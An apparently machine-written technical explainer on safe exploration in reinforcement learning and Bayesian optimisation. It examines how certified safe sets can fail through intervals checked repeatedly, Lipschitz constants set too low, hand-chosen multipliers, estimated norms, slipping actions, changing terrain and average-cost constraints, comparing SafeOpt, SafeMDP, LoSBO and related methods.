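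For example, take three cells A, B and C, each one unit from the other two. The agent can stay in A or move to B. From B it can only go to C, and from C only to A. The seed set contains A, and a good reading there certifies both B and C. C is two moves away, so the first update adds only B. As in the earlier three-cell corridor, no expanders remain, and the ε rule ends exploration with the set {A, B}. If the agent then goes to B for a reward, its only move is to C, which is outside the set.

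C happens to be safe, but a program that finds no permitted action may do anything. Repeated expansion avoids this problem too, because it adds C before the agent stops. ES2 would not stop here anyway, because every policy leads from B to C, which is outside the set. In continuous systems, a backup controller serves the same purpose as the permitted move.

### Intervals that hold at every time

The induction requires all the intervals to be correct at the same time. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the number of readings is fixed in advance, say at 20. But the agent checks after every reading and certifies a cell as soon as the lower bound is high enough, so it is especially likely to act just after a run of readings that are high by chance, when the lower bound may be too high.

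The table shows how the chance of at least one wrong interval grows. The second column assumes independent errors, as there would be for readings in separate cells. The third column is for a single cell with normally distributed noise, where the agent recomputes the average after each reading and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of that average.

| Number of checks | Independent errors | One running average |
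|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37% |

Errors accumulate more slowly for a running average because successive averages share most of their readings. But if the agent continues long enough, some interval will almost certainly miss the true value.

The agent keeps the intersection of all intervals so far, so it never corrects a lower bound that was too high. If a later interval does not overlap with the interval that had that bound, the intersection becomes empty. An empty intersection proves that at least one interval was wrong or that the safety function has changed, so a program should then halt the agent.

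The proofs avoid the accumulation by using wider intervals, which hold at all times simultaneously with probability 1 − Δ. Δ is therefore the failure probability for the whole run, regardless of how long it lasts or what data lead the agent to stop. Murali and colleagues start from a bound that holds at all times for one state and one function, then divide the failure probability equally among all states and both functions. On their 20 × 20 grid, with a total failure probability of 5%, each of the 800 state-function pairs gets 1/16,000.

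Requiring the interval to hold at all times, at every state and for both functions makes it moderately wider. After 97 nearby readings, the noise part of the interval extends 4.9 standard errors on either side. It would extend 3.3 if the interval had to hold at all times for only one function at one state, and 1.96 for a single check under normal noise. Holding at all times therefore makes the noise part about two-thirds wider, and covering every state and both functions widens it by about half again.

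Safety depends only on the safety intervals. If the reward intervals are wrong, the agent may stop at the wrong time or settle in a low-reward cell, but it will still be in a cell certified as safe.

### A Lipschitz constant set too low

Even with correct intervals, the agent can certify unsafe cells if L is too small. In the corridor, the true values are 2.0, 1.8, 1.4, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, and the largest step between neighbours is 0.9. Suppose the designer sets L to only 0.5, and the agent has measured cell 5 as 0.4 ± 0.05. The lower bound for cell 6 is then 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so the agent still cannot certify cell 6 from its measurement of cell 5. It could do so only if L were at most 0.35.

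But cell 4 certifies cell 6 from two units away. If the agent has measured cell 4 as 1.2 ± 0.05, the lower bound for cell 6 is 1.15 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is above the threshold. The table gives the largest L at which each cell would falsely certify cell 6, assuming the agent knows every value to within 0.05.

| Measured cell | Distance to cell 6 | Largest L that certifies cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
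| 1 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 |

The cell next to the danger is the most reliable indicator of it, but the agent accepts a certificate from any cell. Any L between 0.575 and 0.9 is also wrong but causes no violation at this precision, so a run without violations does not show that L is correct.

Stopping early can hide the same mistake. With the noise from the earlier runs and L = 0.5, the agent needs 25 readings in cell 4 to certify cell 6 as safe. Under the ε rule with ε = 0.5, it stops after 16 readings, when l(4) is 0.95 and the lower bound for cell 6 is still −0.05. With ε = 0.1, it continues until it certifies cell 6, which is unsafe, and may then enter it in search of reward.

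Estimating L from data is risky for the same reason. The largest step in cells 1 to 4 is 0.4. Adding a 10% margin gives L = 0.44, and the agent then certifies cell 6 from cell 4, but the steep drop lies beyond the cells it has measured. Murali and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate than the norm behind the Gaussian-process intervals. However, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al.) rejects such estimates where no violation is acceptable, because the measurements used for the estimate must also be safe.

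A tiny change in a controller setting is also likely to cause a large change in performance near unsafe regions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant a at each step. With a = 0.9999 the system slowly settles, and with a = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially.

### Multipliers and norms that are too small

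The proofs often require so many standard deviations in a Gaussian-process interval that the agent cannot explore. Designers therefore usually choose the number by hand, such as 2 or 3. Fiedler and co-authors knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the proven bounds.

They tested the multiplier 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, generating 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. On average, the function left the intervals somewhere in 27% of the sets. Such an error doesn't always lead to an unsafe choice, since it may occur far from any point the agent uses for a certificate, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. The table gives the results for SafeOpt and for LoSBO, an alternative they propose. Performance is the height of the final choice above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest possible height.

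| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

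The last three SafeOpt rows use the proven formula with a permitted failure probability of 1%. With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate across functions is still below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. On the worst function, the agent made an unsafe choice in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, while the guarantee would have allowed about 100. An operator has only one real function and can't know whether its failure rate is closer to the average or the worst.

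Overstating the norm causes no violations, but it prevents exploration. Even with the true norm, almost a third of the runs never started. Designers therefore prefer smaller multipliers.

An incorrect kernel can also invalidate the intervals. When Fiedler and co-authors set the length scale to four times its true value, which implies a much smoother function, violations occurred again. The published rates are inconsistent, however, because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case.

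The same problem affects agents that move between states. SafeMDP and SNO-MDP stayed safe in the Mars simulations, but the proofs do not cover those results because the multiplier was only 1.4. The baseline with ES2 that had one violation in 2026 also used a hand-set multiplier, so that violation is no evidence against the induction.

The printed formula for SNO-MDP also contains an error. Wachi and Sui base their intervals on a theorem that multiplies the standard deviation by the norm plus a noise term. They instead define β as a bound on the squared norm plus the noise term, and multiply by √β. For a norm of 2 and a noise term of 2, the theorem requires 4 standard deviations, but their formula gives √6, or about 2.4. A designer who wants the guarantee should use the theorem's multiplier.

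### Certifying from the noise bound alone: LoSBO

Fiedler and co-authors propose two remedies. Real-β-SafeOpt computes the multiplier from the proven formula at each step. This is the version in the table with the true norm, and it still requires the designer to know that norm. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) removes the norm from the safety test. Its agent certifies s from a single reading y at s′ if

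y − E − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where E is a limit that the noise never exceeds. The true value at s′ is at least y − E, so the induction works as before. There are no error probabilities to add up, because the limit holds for every reading. If E and L are correct, the agent is certain to stay safe, whatever multiplier it uses to choose its next measurement.

In the corridor with L = 1, suppose the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3, and E = 0.3. To certify cell 5, the agent needs a reading of at least 1.3 in cell 4, where the true value is 1.2. Each reading has a one in three chance of being that high, so the agent usually succeeds within a few attempts.

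Fiedler and co-authors also recommend doubling E if false alarms cause serious problems. Near the threshold, noise can push a safe state's reading below h, and the operator may then trigger an emergency stop. But with E = 0.6, the agent would need a reading of 1.6 in cell 4, where the highest possible reading is 1.5, so it would never certify cell 5.

SafeMDP's agent can stop when the intervals at its expanders are narrow, because the same intervals determine what it certifies as safe. LoSBO does not use these intervals to certify safety, so narrow intervals no longer show that the certified set is complete. Fiedler and co-authors found no simple way to transfer SafeOpt's exploration proof to LoSBO. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore in some unusual cases, although no such case occurred in their tests.

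LoSBO had the best results in the table, but it used a reliable Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and co-authors calculated from the complete test function and then increased by 10%. In practice, an operator would have to supply the constant from knowledge of the system, and an underestimate would cause the false certificates described above.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and co-authors instead estimate the norm and use it to limit how fast the function can change, so the designer doesn't have to supply L. At each iteration, the agent generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, allowing for noise. It calculates their norms, discards some of the largest as outliers and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. At the paper's settings, it may discard just under 80. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which the agent uses as a minimum for the bound,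 but the proof doesn't depend on that estimate.

The agent can also estimate separate norms for small regions. A function may be smooth where the agent explores and rough elsewhere, so a local norm often permits more exploration than the norm of the whole function.

In a simple test where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when its norm was set to 1 and explored too cautiously to find the maximum when it was set to 25. The new method found the maximum without an unsafe choice. Tokmak and co-authors then trained policies for six simulated tasks, changed the simulations (by adding wind to a lunar landing, for example) and used each method to adjust the policies. Their method improved the reward in all six tasks and stayed safe. SafeOpt often violated the constraint with a small norm, and with a large norm it mostly explored very little or stopped too soon. On a real pendulum,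 the new method tuned two controller settings in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. At the paper's settings, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so up to about one run in nine could include an unsafe trial. This guarantee holds with only 99% confidence, because an unlucky set of random functions could make the norm bound too low. The estimates did better in a test on 200 functions with known norms, where the bound was too low for only two.

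The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and co-authors acknowledge that no one can verify this in practice. If the real terrain has a kind of cliff that the random functions rarely produce, the estimate may be too low. The designer has to choose a distribution instead of guessing the norm.

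The proof also has a problem with repeated checks. Each new estimate has up to a 10% chance of being too low, and the agent keeps the lowest estimate so far, which is too low if any one of them is. With ten independent estimates, the chance of this could reach 65%. The real estimates share data, so the chance is probably much lower, but the proof does not establish that it stays at 10%.

An agent with a fixed number of iterations could avoid the problem by dividing the permitted error among them. For 30 iterations at the same overall settings, it would need a little over 3,000 random functions per iteration instead of 1,000.

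### Wrong moves, changing terrain and a false seed

Even if every certificate is correct, the agent can end up in an uncertified state when an action doesn't move it as planned. Suppose each action in the corridor has a 1% chance of moving the agent one cell to the right instead. An agent that takes three actions in cell 5 has about a 3% chance of slipping into the unsafe cell. If it settles in cell 5 to collect reward, the chance rises to 63% after 100 steps. An agent that stopped early and settled in cell 2 would have to slip four times in a row to reach the unsafe cell, and the chance of this starting at any given step is one in a hundred million. Early stopping helps here because it keeps the agent away from the edge, but the proof of safety no longer applies to either agent.

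A change in the terrain invalidates old certificates. If a rockslide lowers g(2) from 1.8 to −0.5, the agent keeps its earlier lower bound of 1.5 and still treats the cell as safe. New readings would eventually make the intersection of the intervals empty, but the agent may have to enter the cell to take them. SNO-MDP's violations in the 2023 tests, where the safety threshold changed over time, had a similar cause. An agent in a changing environment has to discard old readings or widen its intervals as the readings age. It also needs a plan for leaving a state whose certificate has expired.

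If a seed state is unsafe, the induction fails at its first step. The agent sets the lower bound of every seed state to h before it takes any readings, and the bound never falls. If g(1) were −0.2, the agent would be in an unsafe state from the start. Its intervals for cell 1 would eventually lie entirely below 0, and the agent could detect the mistake from the empty intersection, but only after it had been in the unsafe state. The error does not make the agent falsely certify other cells, because a lower bound of exactly h cannot certify a state at any positive distance. It can still make other cells dangerous if the only way back from them is through cell 1.

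### Constraints that hold only on average

Many methods for large or continuous problems use a different idea of safety. Policy gradient methods, for example, improve a policy through many small adjustments to its parameters, without a list of certified states. Many such methods guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint only after convergence, as Murali and colleagues note. An operator who stops one earlier may therefore be left with a policy that violates the constraint.

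Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, guarantee that the policies are feasible throughout learning. An operator can therefore stop after any update and still have a policy that satisfies the constraint, much as an agent with a certified set can. But, as in SWEET, the constraint limits the expected total cost, here with later costs discounted, so individual trajectories may exceed the limit.

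In the example for SWEET, where a crash cost 1 and the limit was 0.01, a feasible policy could crash in 1% of episodes. Discounting changes little if crashes happen early. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash over 500 trajectories of learning is 99.3%. By contrast, if an agent with a certified set has Δ = 0.05 and its assumptions hold, it has at least a 95% chance of never entering an unsafe state during the run. To get the same assurance from the average constraint over 500 trajectories, the operator would have to lower the limit to about 0.0001.

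Discounting can hide late crashes as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the total, so a policy that always crashes at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.05. An average constraint suits costs that build up gradually, such as energy use or wear, because better trajectories can offset a bad one, but a rover that falls into a crater has no later trajectories to compensate.
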